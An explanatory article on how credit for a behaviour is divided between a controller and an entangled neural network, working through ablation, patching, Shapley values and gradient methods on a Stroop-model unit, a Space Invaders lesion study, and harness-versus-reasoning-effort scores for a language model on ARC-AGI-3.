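# Attributing decisions in systems where a controller and a learned network are entangled

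## What it means for a controller and a network to be entangled

In work on AI systems, attribution means assigning a behaviour, or a share of it, to one of the components that produced it. Engineers do this to trace faults, and safety researchers do it to find which component holds a goal or a plan, and so which one to inspect. The difficulty depends mostly on how the components connect.

In one design for a warehouse robot, a planner writes an order, such as "fetch box 14 from shelf C", and a separate navigation program carries it out. Anyone can read the order, and a person could type the same words and get the same trip. If the robot comes back with box 15, reading the order shows whether the planner or the program went wrong. In another design, instead of a readable order, the planner outputs a few hundred numbers that strengthen some of a neural network's internal signals and weaken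 others while the network processes the camera image. The effect of these numbers depends on the network that receives them, so the same numbers would send a robot with a differently trained network somewhere else. If this robot comes back with box 15, inspecting the planner alone therefore reveals very little about what went wrong.

A neural network is a large set of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on a number, its activation. Training adjusts the weights. A *controller* is the part of a system that sets how another part processes its input, by choosing, gating, adding to or remembering something. The planner that works through numbers is one example. A controller may be a few lines of ordinary software or another neural network. The *learned network* is the trained neural network whose processing the controller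 shapes.

Two parts are *entangled* when the effect of one on behaviour depends on the state or training of the other. By this definition, even the written order is entangled with the navigation program, since the order would have no effect if the program were broken. Entanglement therefore comes in degrees, and the economist Herbert Simon called the mild end of the scale near-decomposability. A one-line description of the navigation program is enough to predict what an order will do, but no such description exists for the planner's numbers. When the dependence is that strong, the separate effects of two parts may not add up to their joint effect.

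*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, uses the word in much this sense. It contrasts the strict boundaries of good conventional software with machine-learning systems, where altering one input can change the weight the model gives to all the others. The paper calls this "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In one example, a model takes in a miscalibrated signal from another system. Training fits the model to the error, so correcting the signal later without notice disrupts the model.

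A controller need not be separate from what it controls. Badre's *Brain Networks for Cognitive Control* describes a dispute among neuroscientists over whether the brain's controller is separate. On the "modulatory" view, control sits outside the path from stimulus to action and works like a switch operator on a railway. Without it, actions still occur, but they are mostly automatic. On the "transmissive" view, the controller is part of the path, so removing it would also remove the processing. Badre considers the evidence for the transmissive view limited so far. He also retells the example of a bee swarm that chooses a hive site although no single bee knows of both candidates, so there is control without a controller. He doubts that the brain works entirely this way, but the example is a reason not to assume that controlled behaviour always has a controlling part behind it.

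### Ways of coupling the two

A controller can get a hold on a network in several ways, and one system may use more than one of them.

- Choosing what the network sees: software deletes the older half of a long conversation before a language model processes the rest.
- Selecting which parts run: Kirsch, Kunze and Barber (2018), in *Modular Networks*, built a controller that picks, for each input, one or three small sub-networks out of a pool of up to 15.
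- Multiplying activity, or gating: in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), a number between 0 and 1 multiplies the output of a component, so that a value near 0 all but silences it.
- Adding to activity: a researcher adds a fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to a language model's activations, and its replies turn more formal.
- Writing weights: a hypernetwork, as *GNN-FiLM* (2019) defines it, is a neural network that computes the parameters of another.
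- Training the two together: a planner and a motor network learn from the same errors, and the weights of each come to suit the quirks of the other.

Multiplication entangles the controller and the network immediately, because its effect depends on the signal already there. Doubling a signal of zero, for example, does nothing. Addition entangles them at the next layer. The controller may add the same vector whatever the network is computing, but that layer is nonlinear, so the vector's later effect depends on the activity it is added to. Many systems use both operations. In *FiLM*, Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017) had a network answer questions about pictures, using the wording of each question as conditioning information to rescale and shift the visual features, so that the network processed the same picture differently for different questions. Baldi and Vershynin, in *Foundations of Attention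 Mechanisms in Deep Neural Network Architectures*, count 18 possible classes of such mechanisms, which differ in where the signal comes from, what it acts on, and whether it adds or multiplies.

A hand-written controller has the same problem. *ExGate* (2018) describes a symbolic program, entirely outside the network, that gates the outputs of one shared set of feature-detecting neurons according to the task. Although the boundary between the code and the network is clear, the effect of each gate still depends on what the gated neurons learned to detect.

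Joint training, unlike the rest of the list, acts before the system runs and leaves no signal to inspect afterwards. It is usually done by end-to-end learning, which *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) describes as gradient-based training of the whole system, including peripheral modules. (Gradient-based training adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error of the final output.) As they train together, the controller and the network adapt to each other, which is called *co-adaptation*. Kirsch and colleagues describe an extreme case that was a problem in earlier systems. The sub-networks that the controller selects more often early on train faster, so it selects them even more, until it uses only a few. They avoided this "module collapse" by giving both the controller and the sub-networks many training steps between reassignments of inputs. Still, in any jointly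 trained system, what a sub-network can do after training depends partly on which inputs the controller sent it early on.

### Boxes in the diagram and divisions of labour

A *module* is a part that one can describe, change or replace without redescribing the rest. People apply the word on three grounds. A part may be a module by construction, if it has its own box in the diagram and few connections to its neighbours. It may be a module by function, which the survey *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023) explains as the extent to which a sub-network can do a sub-task independently. Or it may be a module by training history, if it learned its task before it was connected to the other parts.

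Components drawn as separate boxes in a diagram may not divide the work the way the diagram suggests. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested whether structural separation leads to specialisation in a deliberately easy case. They built a network from two modules of 25 neurons each and showed each module its own handwritten digit. The network had to return one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not. The obvious solution is for each module to recognise its own digit and send the other module a single bit, odd or even. They then varied the share of possible connections between the modules. With only about one in nine of those connections in place, a level that standard measures count as very modular, the modules still specialised only weakly. Specialisation rose sharply only when almost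 no connections were left. In an earlier version with 100 neurons per module, Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, found that two of their three measures started to rise only below one connection in a hundred.

These are toy networks, and the threshold will surely differ elsewhere, but the reason for the result is general. Training rewards only the final output, regardless of which part does the work, so if a channel between two boxes is open and useful, the trained system will use it. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022) reports a similar result on synthetic tasks built from separate rules. Modular systems trained end to end beat undivided ones, but often by a small margin, and their modules did not specialise well. Systems with the correct division of labour built in did much better, especially when there were many rules.

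A network can also have separable functions that nobody built in separately. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks (networks that feed their own activity back in at each time step) on 11 cognitive tasks. They looked for a double dissociation, the neurologist's standard, in which damage to one place impairs function A and spares B, and damage to another place does the reverse. In one type of network, removing any group of neurons hurt both tasks, and the index of double dissociation was 0.00. When they instead removed *directions* in the activity, which are combinations of many neurons, the index rose to 0.37, and to 0.47 with a looser choice of directions. Networks of another type, whose neurons do divide up by task, scored between 0.59 and 0.73. The tasks in this comparison have no computation in common,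 which makes it a favourable case, but the result shows that a separable function can sit in neurons that serve several functions.

Training history can also show whether a controller and a network depend on each other. In *Fine-tuning hierarchical circuits through learned stochastic co-modulation*, Haimerl, Simoncelli and Savin first trained a network to recognise single digits, then froze its weights and trained only a modulator, a fluctuating signal that changes the gain of chosen neurons. This made the modulator dependent on the network but not the reverse. The modulator's settings would be useless on another network, while the network returns to its earlier behaviour when the modulation is turned off.

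### Three meanings of "which part decided?"

A hypothetical post office in Sofia sorts letters with three components. A learned network reads handwritten addresses in Latin and Cyrillic script. Some letter shapes occur in both alphabets with different sounds (the Cyrillic Р is an R), so a controller checks the stamp and switches off the network's features for Latin script if the stamp is Bulgarian. A directory program then matches the network's reading to the most similar town name. If someone puts a Bulgarian stamp on a letter to Vienna and writes the address in Latin script, the controller switches off the Latin features and the network produces a garbled string. The directory program matches that string to Varna, and the letter is sent there.

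The controller made the difference in this one output. With the gate set the other way and all else equal, the letter would have gone to Vienna.

Where does the competence lie? In the network, because the controller cannot tell an A from a B.

To get different behaviour, the post office may well not need to change either the stamp rule or the network. A better stamp rule won't help, because stamps don't show which script an address is written in, and the network can already read both alphabets. The letter will go to the right country if the post office adds a line to the directory program that rejects poor matches and triggers a second reading with the gate reversed.

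The question "which part decided?" therefore has three correct answers for the same misdirected letter. Someone who mistakes the answer about the gate for the answer about what to repair will spend a month working on stamps without fixing the problem. The answers can also change independently. If the next letter has a smudged postcode and the gate is set correctly, the network makes the difference for that letter, but the competence is still in the same place.

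The experiment by Haimerl and colleagues has the same structure. After its initial training, the network could tell a 1 from a 7, but it fell to near chance when other digits appeared elsewhere in the picture, even though it still had the knowledge it needed. Turning on the trained modulator improved the results. Retraining all the weights did too, but generally needed many more examples. The choice between such options depends on the resources each one needs and its side effects as much as on where any ability is. Sculley and colleagues describe systems that combine several models whose errors tend to cancel. Improving one model is the natural choice, but it can make the whole system less accurate, because that model's remaining errors may coincide more often with those of the others.

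### Removing, swapping and retraining parts

Most large language models are transformers, and their layout affects any attempt to test their parts. A transformer cuts text into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word, and keeps a running vector (a list of perhaps several thousand numbers) for each token, called the *residual stream*. The stream passes through a stack of layers, often dozens. In each layer, multiple attention heads working in parallel bring in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward step computes on each token's vector separately. Both steps read from the residual stream and add their results back to it, and the model predicts the next token from the vector that comes out of the last layer. Layer 5 has no separate connection to layer 30. Whatever it adds goes into a common sum that every later layer can use. This makes the stream a convenient place for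 a controller to act, but it also makes it hard to find a boundary between parts there.

*Ablation* means removing or neutralising a component to see what changes. Researchers set its activity to zero, as Saha and colleagues did at every time step, or to its average over many inputs. Using the average is less disruptive, because the rest of the network may never have received a zero from that component in training. Ablation can understate a component's role, because another component may take over its job, or overstate it, because the removal may disrupt neighbouring components that have nothing to do with the function being studied. Béna and Goodman cite neuroscience research finding that single lesions are insufficient for inferring causes, even in double-dissociation studies.

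*Patching* replaces a component's activity in one run with its activity from another run. The two inputs usually differ in one detail, so if the output changes to match, the component was carrying that detail. *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations* (2024) applied this to a transformer trained on a memory task, in which the model must compare a new symbol with the one it stored earlier under a given label, or register. Before the edit, 74.1% of the attention went to the stored item with the original register. When the experimenters patched in a different register, attention moved to the item stored under that register, and the model used that item in its comparison every time. Patching in a different symbol left the attention where it was. Ablation could have shown that this part of the network mattered, but patching also showed that it used the register to find the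 stored item.

Both are *run-time tests*, which change a component of the finished system without retraining it. A *retraining test* changes a component and trains the system again. The results can differ sharply. Correcting the miscalibrated signal in the finished system lowers performance, which makes the error look useful, but a model retrained with the corrected signal should do at least as well as before. Run-time results describe the system as it stands, including its co-adaptation, while retraining results show what a system of that design needs.

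*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) uses retraining to test how gates affect a handful of activations that grow enormously larger than the rest in certain language models. The experimenters trained variants of one model, with gates added to some layers or removed from others, and measured the activations after every billion tokens of training. Adding gates to the full-attention layers made the giant activations much smaller, but their pattern across the layers remained. Removing the original gates from the other layers made the activations somewhat larger. The original gates therefore affect the size of the activations but are not necessary for their pattern. Switching those gates off in the finished model could not have established this, because every other weight had been trained with them in place.

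Competence is harder to test than either of these. A part that has never worked alone usually can't show what it can do alone, and training it to do so changes it. The usual compromise is a probe, a small readout trained on the frozen part's activity to see whether it can do the sub-task. In their 2021 experiments, Béna and Goodman found that an ordinary readout did very well even on a network with random, untrained weights, because the activity preserved enough of the original picture for the readout to recognise it by itself. They had to restrict the signal to five neurons before the score reflected anything the network had learned.

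## How credit is divided between parts that interact

Ablation and patching both give a number for each part they test. When two parts interact, that number depends on which test is used, and often on a choice the experimenter made without much thought. This happens even in a single artificial neuron with two inputs, which is small enough to check by hand.

### One unit from a model of the Stroop task

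In the Stroop task, a psychology experiment, people see a colour word printed in coloured ink and have to name the ink. If the word GREEN appears in red ink, they take about 100 milliseconds longer to say "red" than they do for a row of red Xs. When they read the word instead, the ink has almost no effect on their speed. Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990), in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, built a small neural network that behaves the same way. It has one pathway for ink colours and another for words, and both lead to the same two responses, "red" and "green". A task signal, which stands for the instruction to name colours or to read words, makes one pathway responsive. The task signal is the controller, and the pathways are the learned network.

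Each unit in the middle of a pathway adds its inputs to a fixed number, its bias. It then passes the sum, called the net input, through the logistic function:

$$\text{output} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\text{net input}}}$$

This squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The curve is steep around a net input of zero and almost flat far away from it. The bias is −4, so a resting unit sits on the flat part, where a stimulus hardly moves it. The task signal adds 4, which cancels the bias and brings the unit to the steepest point of the curve. The stimulus, say red ink, adds 2. (That is its weight before training, which raises it to 2.20 in the colour pathway and 2.63 in the word pathway.)

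| Inputs present | Net input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | 0.018 |
| Stimulus only | −2 | 0.119 |
| Task signal only | 0 | 0.500 |
| Both | 2 | 0.881 |

Together the two inputs raise the output by 0.863. How much of that gain is due to the task signal?

### Removing parts, adding parts, and averaging

Ablation starts from the unit with both inputs and removes one. Removing the task signal lowers the output from 0.881 to 0.119, so the task signal is credited with 0.762. Removing only the stimulus lowers the output to 0.500, so the stimulus is credited with 0.381. These credits sum to 1.142, more than the total gain of 0.863. One could equally start from the resting unit and add one input. The task signal is then credited with 0.482 and the stimulus with 0.101, which leaves 0.280 of the gain credited to neither input.

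That missing 0.280 is the *interaction term*, the part of a joint effect that is not the sum of the separate effects:

$$0.881 - 0.500 - 0.119 + 0.018 = 0.280$$

Ablation counts the interaction between the two inputs twice, because removing either input destroys it. Testing each input alone leaves it out, because it appears only when both are present. If an ablation study attributes 88% of a behaviour to one component and 44% to another, as it would here, the total above 100% is not necessarily an error. The interaction, 0.280, makes up 37% of what the unit loses without the task signal and 73% of what it loses without the stimulus, because the stimulus contributes less on its own.

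The *Shapley value* is a way to make the credits add up. It comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide what a coalition earns among its members. Put the parts in some order, add them one by one, and note how much each part changes the outcome when it arrives. A part's Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\big[v(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}) - v(S_i(R))\big]$$

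Here *n* is the number of parts, *R* runs over all *n*! orders, *S<sub>i</sub>*(*R*) is the set of parts that come before part *i* in that order, and *v* is the outcome when only the parts in a given set are present.

Two inputs can be added in only two orders, and each input's Shapley value is the average of what it adds in each. The task signal adds 0.482 if it comes first and 0.762 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.622. The stimulus adds 0.101 or 0.381, which averages to 0.241. The two values sum to 0.863, the total that both inputs add together. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) lists summing to the total among the properties that make the method fair, along with equal shares for interchangeable parts and zero for any part that never contributes.

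With two parts, the Shapley value credits each part with its solo effect plus half of the interaction. The equal split is a fairness convention. Nothing in the unit corresponds to half an interaction, and researchers dispute whether such shares mean anything.

### The interaction depends on what one measures

Before the logistic function, the task signal adds 4 to the net input whether or not the stimulus is present, and the stimulus always adds 2. The interaction term is therefore zero, and every method gives the task signal two thirds of the credit. After the logistic function, the same unit with the same inputs has a large interaction, and the task signal's Shapley share is 72%.

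Measuring the effects as ratios gives a third result. The task signal alone multiplies the resting output by 28, and the stimulus alone multiplies it by 6.6. If they acted independently on this scale, the two together would multiply it by 184, but they multiply it by only 49. The interaction is therefore positive when measured in differences, zero in net input and negative in ratios.

This choice of scale comes up often with language models. A language model computes a raw score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities with a function closely related to the logistic function. Experimenters may report a component's effect on the raw score, the probability or the log probability, and two components that interact on one of these scales may be additive on another. A claim that two components interact is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the scale. Some scales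 are easier to justify than others. In the Stroop model, the next layer receives the unit's output and never its net input, so the interaction in the output is the one that affects the rest of the network.

The choice of which output to measure can also reverse the ranking. The colour pathway has a second unit, for green. Red ink adds 2 to the red unit and subtracts 2 from the green one, while the task signal adds 4 to both. To tell red from green, the next layer needs the difference between the two units. With the task signal alone, both units are at 0.500, so the difference is zero. With red ink alone, the difference is 0.117, and with both inputs it is 0.762. The Shapley values for the difference are 0.439 for the stimulus and 0.322 for the task signal, so the stimulus now ranks first.

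Cohen and colleagues call the effect of the task signal "strictly modulatory" because it reaches all the units of a pathway with equal strength and carries no information about which colour is present. This is true of the difference, to which the task signal contributes nothing by itself. It isn't true of the output of a single unit, which the task signal raises from 0.018 to 0.500 without any stimulus. An experimenter who recorded only the "red" unit could easily mistake the task signal for a sign that the ink is red.

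Training the network can also shift credit away from the controller, even when the controller doesn't change. Cohen and colleagues trained their network on words ten times as often as on colours, which raised the stimulus weight in the word pathway to 2.63. With that weight, the task signal's Shapley share of a unit's output falls from 72% to 66%, although the experimenters kept the task signal and its connections fixed throughout.

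### When the controller also changes the network's state

So far, the task signal hasn't affected whether the stimulus is present. But many controllers also change the network's input. For example, a planner that makes a robot's vision more sensitive to boxes may also turn the camera towards the shelf, which brings more boxes into view. The box in view is a *mediator*, something that the controller changes and that in turn changes the behaviour.

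The original Stroop model has no such route, but one is easy to add. Suppose the task signal also directs the gaze, which raises the chance that the stimulus registers from 0.3 to 0.8. The unit's average output over many trials is then 0.048 without the task signal and 0.805 with it, a total effect of 0.756. Some of this effect comes from the additional stimuli that register because of the task signal, and some comes from the interaction, but the two parts overlap.

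Epidemiologists have the same problem when a gene variant makes people more likely to smoke and also makes smoking more harmful to them. In 2014, Tyler VanderWeele proposed splitting the total effect into four components.

| Component | Calculation | Value | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | 0.500 − 0.018 | 0.482 | The task signal raises the output without any stimulus |
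| Reference interaction | 0.280 × 0.3 | 0.084 | The task signal amplifies a stimulus that would have registered anyway |
| Mediated interaction | 0.280 × (0.8 − 0.3) | 0.140 | The task signal amplifies a stimulus that registers only because of the task signal |
| Pure indirect effect | 0.101 × (0.8 − 0.3) | 0.051 | The task signal lets a stimulus register, which would raise the output even without amplification |

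(The rounded values sum to 0.757, the exact ones to 0.756.)

The mediated interaction is the hardest of these to picture. *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* uses three hypothetical examples to distinguish it from pure mediation, which looks very similar. In the Stroop unit, letting the extra stimuli in but withholding the amplification removes the mediated interaction and leaves the pure indirect effect. Because the mediated interaction involves both routes, it counts towards both totals. A quarter of the task signal's effect involves mediation and 30% involves interaction, but adding these to get 55% would count the mediated interaction twice.

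An engineer may only need to separate the controlled direct effect from the other three components combined. If the stimulus never registered, the controlled direct effect of 0.482 would remain and the other three would disappear. Blocking the stimulus therefore removes 36% of the task signal's effect, and the engineer can establish this without distinguishing the three components from one another.

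Telling them apart is difficult in medicine because it requires knowing what would happen to a carrier of the gene variant who smoked only as much as they would have without it. Nobody can observe such a person, so epidemiologists estimate averages over a population and have to assume, among other things, that no hidden factor affects both the smoking and the disease. In a neural network, the experimenter can produce the equivalent case by patching.

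Patching the network's state (here, whether the stimulus registered) from runs with the task signal into runs without it raises the average output from 0.048 to 0.099. This gain of 0.051 is the pure indirect effect. Patching in the opposite direction, from runs without the task signal into runs with it, lowers the average output from 0.805 to 0.614. This loss of 0.190 is the pure indirect effect plus the mediated interaction. Both experiments patch the same component and both results are correct, but they differ by almost a factor of four because only the second includes the interaction. Reporting only one direction therefore in effect decides whether the component gets credit for the interaction, while reporting both lets readers calculate the interaction by subtraction.

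### Gradients and the choice of baseline

Patching and ablation need at least one new run for every component they test, which takes a lot of compute in a network with millions of components. *Gradient attribution* needs much less. The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to a component, or how much the output changes per small change in that component. A single backward pass gives the slopes for all components. Multiplying a component's slope by the difference between its actual value and its "absent" value estimates the effect of ablating it.

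For the Stroop unit with both inputs present, the slope is 0.105. The task signal gets 4 × 0.105 = 0.420 and the stimulus gets 0.210, against 0.762 and 0.381 for real ablation. The estimates are too low because they assume the slope stays constant, but the curve gets much steeper as the output falls. The error is worse at rest, where the slope is only 0.018. There the gradient predicts that switching on the task signal will raise the output by 0.071, but the output rises by 0.482. This is a serious weakness for anyone studying controllers, because a pathway that a controller has switched off has almost no slope, even if switching it on would have a large effect. A slope for each component also contains no interaction term, since it describes the effect of changing that component while the others stay fixed.

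*Integrated gradients* is a refinement that moves all inputs together, in small steps, from their absent values to their actual ones and adds up the changes along the way. The resulting credits sum to the total gain. For the Stroop unit, they are 0.575 for the task signal and 0.288 for the stimulus, a ratio of exactly two to one, because each step of the task signal moves the net input twice as far as each step of the stimulus. Shapley values sum to the same total but give the task signal 0.622, so requiring credits to sum to the total gain is not enough to determine how to divide them.

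All these numbers also depend on the *baseline*, the value that stands for a component's absence. The baseline for the task signal has been zero so far, but it could also be the signal's average. If the task signal is on for half of the inputs, its average is +2. With the stimulus baseline still at zero, the resting unit then starts from a net input of −2 instead of −4.

| Method | Task signal (baseline: off) | Stimulus (baseline: off) | Task signal (baseline: its average) | Stimulus (baseline: off) |
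|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding one part | 0.482 | 0.101 | 0.381 | 0.381 |
| Ablation | 0.762 | 0.381 | 0.381 | 0.381 |
| Shapley value | 0.622 | 0.241 | 0.381 | 0.381 |
| Gradient × distance | 0.420 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.575 | 0.288 | 0.381 | 0.381 |

(The first two columns of values belong to the first baseline and the last two to the second.)

With the new baseline, the task signal and the stimulus receive equal credit, and the interaction falls from 0.280 to zero. Four of the five methods now agree to the last digit. Someone who ran only these calculations would conclude that the unit has two equal, independent inputs. The interaction cancels exactly only by coincidence, but the dependence on the baseline is general. Using zero as the baseline compares the task signal with no task signal, while using the average compares it with a half-strength signal, which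 never occurs in this system.

In patching, the other run serves as the baseline. If one run has both the task signal and the stimulus and the other has neither, patching the task signal into the second run raises its output by 0.482. But if the second run lacks only the stimulus, patching the task signal does nothing, because it was already on. Pairs of inputs that differ in one detail make for clean experiments, but for the same reason, patching between them can't detect a controller that stays the same across the pair. For example, when two prompts have identical instructions and different contents, patching can't find the component that carries the instruction, however much the behaviour depends on it.

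The four-way decomposition also uses a baseline for the mediator. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives its formulas for an arbitrary reference level, and the calculation above used the missing stimulus. With the registered stimulus instead, the controlled direct effect is 0.762 and the reference interaction is −0.196. Their sum is still 0.566, and the mediated interaction and the pure indirect effect don't change. The controller's direct effect can therefore be 0.482 or 0.762 in the same system, so a report of either number needs to include the reference level.

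### Lesioning a network that plays Space Invaders

Two inputs allow only four combinations, so researchers can examine all of them. Larger networks have far too many, so most researchers lesion one part at a time. Fakhar and Hilgetag tested how misleading this is on a network small enough to lesion every part. The network plays Space Invaders, an arcade game in which the player shoots descending aliens and avoids their fire. A separate network compresses each picture of the game into six numbers. The player network receives these numbers for two successive frames, so it can tell which way the shots are moving, and chooses one of six actions. An evolutionary algorithm selected both its wiring and its weights, producing a network with 19 neurons and 51 connections.

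The network played poorly, averaging 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human. But its score dropped to 129 when Fakhar and Hilgetag shuffled its weights, so it had learned something that lesions could damage.

The researchers first disabled every neuron and every connection one at a time, with 512 trials of 16 games each. They then estimated Shapley values by disabling many parts together. The 51 connections have more than two quadrillion possible combinations, too many to test, so the estimates use 1,000 randomly sampled orders, or about 70,000 different combinations of lesions.

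The most damaging single lesion was the removal of neuron 0's connection back to itself. Yet removing the whole neuron, including that connection and its 10 others, did no harm. Whether neuron 0 appeared essential or useless therefore depended on whether the connection or the whole neuron was removed.

Neuron 0 stands for doing nothing. Input neuron −4 excites it, and a connection from neuron 0 back to itself inhibits it. Without this loop, the excitation from −4 dominates, and the player does nothing until the aliens shoot it. Removing the whole neuron leaves the player unable to choose to do nothing, so it plays as usual. Removing both the loop and the connection from −4 also restores normal play, because nothing then excites neuron 0. Neurologists call this the Sprague effect, in which a second lesion repairs the damage done by the first.

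The same calculation as for the Stroop unit shows why single lesions miss half of this. Let the outcome be 1 if the player plays and 0 if it freezes. It freezes only when the connection from −4 is present without the loop. Removing the loop from the intact network lowers the outcome by 1, and removing the connection from −4 doesn't change it, so single lesions make that connection look irrelevant. Its Shapley value is −0.5, because in one of the two orders it is added before the loop and freezes the player. The loop's value is +0.5, and the interaction term is 1.

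Fakhar and Hilgetag found this arrangement in the full network. Both methods ranked the loop as the most important connection, but only the Shapley analysis gave the connection from −4 a large negative value. To measure the interaction between two connections, they took the Shapley value of the pair treated as a single part and subtracted the value that each connection had while the other was disabled. The loop and the connection from −4 had the strongest positive interaction of any pair. They also found other pairs with a Sprague effect, but the number is uncertain because that analysis used only 100 sampled orders and, as they acknowledge, an arbitrary threshold for a notable interaction. The evidence for the main pair is much better because they could also follow the takeover of neuron 0 in recordings of the network's activity.

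They compared the two rankings with another common measure, how strongly the activity of different neurons correlates. The single lesions that changed these correlations most also lowered the score most. The Shapley values showed no such relation. Someone with only single lesions and recordings would have found that the two methods agreed, and would still have missed the role of the connection from −4. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both measurements came from the same single lesions. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, have since extended the use of multiple lesions to contributions that vary over time. They argue that a unit's activity may not reflect its contribution, depending on what the rest of the network does with its signal.

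The experiment used a single network that plays badly, but one clear case is enough to show that lesioning parts one at a time can fail. The network's central circuit is also odd. Fakhar and Hilgetag point out that evolution could have removed the harmful connection but instead added a loop to cancel it. Still, inhibition that holds a competitor in check is not unusual, and a controller that switches off an unwanted pathway does the same thing. They also describe an earlier experiment by Jonas and Kording, who disabled every transistor of a simulated microprocessor, one at a time, and noted which video games would no longer start. Some transistors seemed specific to particular games, but they carried out simple operations that are not specific to any game. Jonas and Kording called such results "grossly misleading".

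Fakhar and Hilgetag treat the Shapley ranking as the more accurate one, and for the two connections they have a mechanism that supports this. The case is less clear for neuron 0, which has the highest Shapley value of all the neurons even though the intact network plays just as well without it. Since a Shapley value is an average over many combinations of parts, the high value must come from networks that had already lost other parts. That value is useful to someone who expects parts to fail, but it would lead someone who only wants to make the intact network smaller to keep a neuron they could delete.

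## GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3: the model or the software around it

When OpenAI launched its language model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a nonprofit called ARC Prize published two scores for it on the same test, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both runs used the same trained network but a different *harness*, the software around a model that decides what it sees, remembers and can do. A harness is a controller written in ordinary code outside the network, so an experimenter can swap it without changing any weights. This makes the controller's effect much easier to separate from the network's in Astra than in a robot whose planner is itself a trained network, or in a language model with a router built into its layers.

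The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the test in March. It is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games, but no leading model reached 1% at launch, as The Decoder reported.

The score measures efficiency as well as success. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who completed it. A model that needs more actions than the median scores lower, so Astra's 62.7% is not the share of games it solved. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

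### What each harness does between two moves

A language model retains nothing from one request to the next, so its only information about the game so far is what the harness sends it. The harness sends the board as a grid of text, the model reasons in private and replies with an action, and the harness passes the action to the game and sends back the new board. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, a structured reply must contain exactly one action, and the harness prompts the model again if the reply is malformed.

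The two harnesses differ in what they keep. With the Standard harness, the model can write notes and choose which to carry forward, but it loses its private reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the official harness of July in more detail. The model could still see its past moves with brief comments, but not the plans behind them. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages, so the model gradually lost the record of its moves too.

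The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer built. For Astra, it preserves hidden reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation gets long, it applies *compaction*, which replaces older material with a summary instead of deleting it.

Neither harness contains any knowledge of the games. Both control the network only by choosing what it sees, but they differ in how much an investigator can reconstruct afterwards. In the Standard harness, anyone can read Astra's notes, though they take some deciphering. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the time, the player's position and that the player is carrying nothing. The adapter scores better, but it preserves Astra's reasoning in a form that ARC Prize can't read, so it leaves a poorer record of why Astra made a particular move.

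### Dividing the score between harness and effort

ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much private reasoning the model does before it replies. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs (rounded here to the nearest $100) on the Semi-Private set, a collection of games that the public can't see:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
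|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

At low effort without the adapter, the score is 17.5%. Raising effort to max adds 45.2 points, while switching the harness to the adapter adds 80.5. Doing both adds 81.1, only 0.6 more than the adapter alone. The Shapley value for the harness is 58.2 points, the average of the adapter's gains at low effort (80.5) and max effort (35.9). The value for effort is 22.9 points, the average of its gains without the adapter (45.2) and with it (0.6). The interaction term is −44.6 points, so the two gains overlap heavily.

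With "none" as the lower level of effort, the same calculation gives different numbers.

| Lower level of effort | Harness | Effort | Total gain | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 58.2 | 22.9 | 81.1 | −44.6 |
| none | 48.7 | 14.7 | 63.4 | −25.6 |

The harness's share now rises from 72% to 77%, although it is credited with fewer points. The interaction shrinks by almost half, even though the harnesses, the network and the top effort level are unchanged.

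Oddly, Astra's Standard score is twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. One possible explanation is that without private reasoning, the model reasons in its visible notes, which the Standard harness keeps, while at low effort it reasons privately and loses the result. This is a guess, and chance may also play a part, because each ARC Prize score comes from a single run. But if the guess is right, the effort setting also changes how much of the model's reasoning the harness can preserve, so the setting and the harness are entangled in a way that no average over orders reveals.

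### How much of the interaction is the ceiling?

If the gains from effort and from the adapter simply added up, Astra at max effort in the adapter would score 17.5 + 80.5 + 45.2 = 143.2%. Because the scale ends at 100%, the other three scores meant that the interaction had to be −43.2 points or lower, and it was −44.6. With "none" as the lower effort level, the limit is −24.2 and the result is −25.6. In both cases, the ceiling makes nearly all of the interaction unavoidable.

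The ceiling also hides differences in skill. At max effort in the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. A model that used only slightly fewer actions than the baseline would score about the same.

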